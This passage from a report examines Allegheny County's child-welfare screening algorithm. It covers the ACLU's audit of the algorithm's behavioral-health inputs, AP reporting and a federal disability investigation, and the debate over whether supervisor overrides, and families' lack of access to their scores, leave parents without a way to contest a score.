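The audited version had three inputs from behavioral health records, which cover mental health and substance use services: whether the alleged victim had any such record, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how recently a parent had used these services. The ACLU researchers searched for pairs of people who were identical on every input except the alleged perpetrator's behavioral health record. In these pairs, the score with the record was 0 to 3 points higher.

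Three extra points make little difference to a family that would otherwise score 6, but they trigger the high-risk protocol for a family that would otherwise score 15. The researchers give several matched examples but no count of families who crossed the cutoff this way, so the number could be small. As with the probation data, removing the behavioral health records hardly changed the model's accuracy.

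The records come from public agencies, so a mother who sees a private therapist for depression probably has no record in the data, while a mother who gets the same treatment through a county program has one. Allegheny County's human services director, Erin Dalton, has said the county might add private insurance data to capture more about wealthier families. That would treat the two mothers more equally by counting the first mother's treatment against her too.

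The county defends its use of these records by saying that they help predict removals. *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* (Ho and Burke, 2023) reports the county's argument that a parent who has a disability might need extra help too. The county also pointed out that other risk assessments use mental health data, and that it had sometimes removed disability-related data when updating the tool. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, told the ABA Journal (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*) that every child welfare risk tool the developers know of includes parents' mental health and substance use.

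The county's claim and the audit's result can both be right, because a behavioral health record can predict removal on its own yet add almost nothing to a model that already uses the family's other records. It is harder to explain why the record predicts removal. Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, told the reporters that parents with disabilities are overrepresented in the system without evidence that they harm their children more often. If courts have removed children from these parents too readily, a model trained on removals will reproduce that pattern in its risk scores.

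Some behavioral health records are relevant, since a parent's untreated addiction can endanger a baby. But the audited inputs mainly show that someone used a service, and a parent who is getting treatment may be safer than one who is avoiding it.

### The Associated Press reports and the federal investigation

In April 2022, an Associated Press (AP) investigation brought these disputes to a wider public. The investigation, available from the Pulitzer Center as *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), reported the racial gap in "mandatory" flags under the first version. The county did not challenge the figures, but Dalton called the study's simulation of decisions without staff a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county uses the tool.

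The gap in flags still matters despite that reply, because the software set a default for the families it flagged. The county also gave the AP an unpublished analysis by the developers that found no statistically significant effect of the tool on the racial gap in investigations. Two years later, after further studies, the county credited the tool with reducing that gap.

The AP reporters could not identify any family the tool had flagged for a mandatory investigation, because family court hearings are closed and the records are sealed. The county told them that families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores. Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, recalled that a judge once demanded a family's score and the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case.

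In January 2023, Ho and Burke reported that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department had been looking into the AFST. According to two anonymous sources, the department's lawyers cited the AP's earlier reporting when they urged people to file formal complaints about possible bias against people with disabilities. Several people had filed such complaints in fall 2022. The county said it had not heard from the department.

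In *Not magic*, Ho and Burke described one of the families that March. Lauren Hackney has attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and Andrew Hackney has a comprehension disorder and nerve damage from a stroke. In 2021, during a national formula shortage, their baby daughter began refusing her bottle. On their pediatrician's advice, they took her to a hospital, where staff found her dehydrated and malnourished. She recovered, but child welfare officials took her into custody. In February 2023, doctors diagnosed her with a disorder that can disrupt her sense of taste. Frank, who represents the father, said she was still struggling to eat in foster care.

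The Hackneys suspect that the AFST singled them out because of their disabilities. They can't check, because the county won't disclose whether they had a score or what it was. A spokesman declined to discuss the family or answer questions about the ACLU's criticisms. Even a high score may not have mattered, because a hospital's report of a malnourished baby would probably have led to an investigation anyway, and state law would have required one if the report counted as severe neglect. The case is weak evidence that the cutoff harms parents with disabilities, but it clearly shows how little a family can find out about its score.

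Frank also told the ABA Journal that a caseworker had said to the Hackneys, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." This conflicts with the county's statement that caseworkers never see the score. The AP had already reported that Frank recalled hearing a social worker discuss a mother's score in court around 2018. County officials said they could not imagine that happening. Both accounts come from the same lawyer, who opposes the tool, and neither has independent support. If either is true, the score can reach people who make later decisions about the family, and a supervisor's chance to override the default comes too early to prevent that.

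According to Frank, the Justice Department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment. The ABA Journal article, from the December 2023–January 2024 issue, appears to be the most recent detailed account, and neither the department nor the county seems to have announced an outcome since. In October 2026, the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page described the tool as in use and did not mention the investigation. The investigation may still be open, or the department may have closed it without a public finding. There is no public federal ruling on whether the AFST violates disability law.

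### What parents and workers said about contesting a score

Parents who have been through an investigation seldom appear in studies of the high-risk protocol. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents affected by child protection agencies and people who worked in the field. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current tools would lead to better outcomes and five agreed. Most participants lived in New York or California, and the discussions covered predictive tools in general, so the results don't measure opinion in Allegheny. The researchers also recruited many participants through an organization for affected parents, which probably attracted critics of the system.

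One mother said that a score would add an "extra layer" for parents to fight, because they would have to challenge a computer system as well as the agency. Some participants wanted researchers to help by studying families who had successfully challenged an agency, or by using data to help parents' advocates check agencies' claims about parents. They also wanted families to have a say in whether agencies used these tools, which goes further than asking for access to a score.

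Participants opposed letting a tool make decisions by itself, but not all of them trusted overrides. Several thought bias would remain as long as workers had discretion. One, a doctoral student who studied public algorithms, wondered whether letting a caseworker override the tool was "just sort of a form of bias in itself."

Workers also expected that if they rejected a warning and a child later died, someone would point out that the tool had identified what the family needed. Allegheny's staff spoke more about being accused of ignoring the tool, so fear of blame may be stronger elsewhere, or workers may find it easier to mention in a workshop than to researchers visiting their office.

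The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied in its April 2024 review that the participants' concerns did not appear justified. It noted that they had not seen the evidence on racial gaps, and that some of their comments were about the child welfare system as a whole. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that predictive tools make racism worse, but it doesn't address the concern of the mother who expected to have to fight a computer system, since evidence about average gaps gives her no way to show that her own score is wrong.

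### Whether a supervisor's sign-off answers the complaints

A supervisor can correct some of the errors that critics describe. If a family scores 19 because of a father's juvenile probation 20 years ago, the supervisor can override the default and explain that the record no longer matters. But the high-risk notice doesn't list the inputs behind the score. A supervisor could find the old probation record in the Data Warehouse and still not know that a mother's therapy added the last two points.

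Overrides also leave most of the racial gap in who gets investigated. Suppose supervisors closed a fifth of the referrals under the protocol without investigation, at the same rate for all families. By the ACLU's figures, the share of households that the protocol sends to an investigator would fall from 33 to about 26 percent for Black households and from 20 to 16 percent for others. The gap would shrink from 13 percentage points to about 10. To close it through overrides, supervisors would have to exempt about 39 percent of the Black households and none of the others, a policy no supervisor could defend. It would be better to correct an unfair selection by changing the model's inputs, the way it scores households, or the cutoff.

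The family has no part in the override. Under the county's published procedure, the screener and supervisor decide from the caller's account and the family's records, usually before anyone has contacted the parents. In a field screen, a worker visits the child before the decision and may speak to a parent, but the procedure includes no step for the parent to respond to the score. If a father has moved out, or the county has confused his records with another man's, he depends on hotline staff to find this out.

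The county's published rules also don't describe any way to appeal the decision to investigate. The ACLU researchers concluded that the tool gives families no meaningful recourse. State law may still allow families to file a complaint or a lawsuit later.

Dalton responds that a family whose case reaches court has a lawyer and a judge who looks at the evidence. Most investigations never get that far, and although a court can protect a parent from losing a child, it can't undo a home visit or an interview with the child's teacher.

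Families had no say in the screening decision before 2016 either, so the high-risk protocol did not create this lack of an appeal. A hotline has good reason not to consult parents first, since a warning could give an abusive parent time to hide evidence or frighten a child into silence. But now a score the parents can't see sets the starting point for the screening decision. Keeping the score secret after the investigation is harder to justify, because by then the parents know that someone has reported them.

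Dalton opposes giving parents their scores because it might discourage them from seeking services. The concern is plausible, but parents would have reason to avoid services only if using them could raise their scores, which is part of the critics' case. The audit found that behavioral health treatment can raise them. Keeping scores secret may not prevent the problem, since some of Frank's clients had already asked whether the county was watching them because they used public assistance.

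Douglas County, Colorado, told the AP in 2022 that it would share scores with families who asked. Larimer County, also in Colorado, planned to share them if it adopted its tool. "It's their life and their history," a Larimer manager told the AP. But in late 2023, an ACLU lawyer told the ABA Journal that the organization knew of no agency that gave parents under investigation their scores. A score alone would be of limited use, because to contest it a parent would also need to see the records behind it and be able to correct them before the next hotline call.
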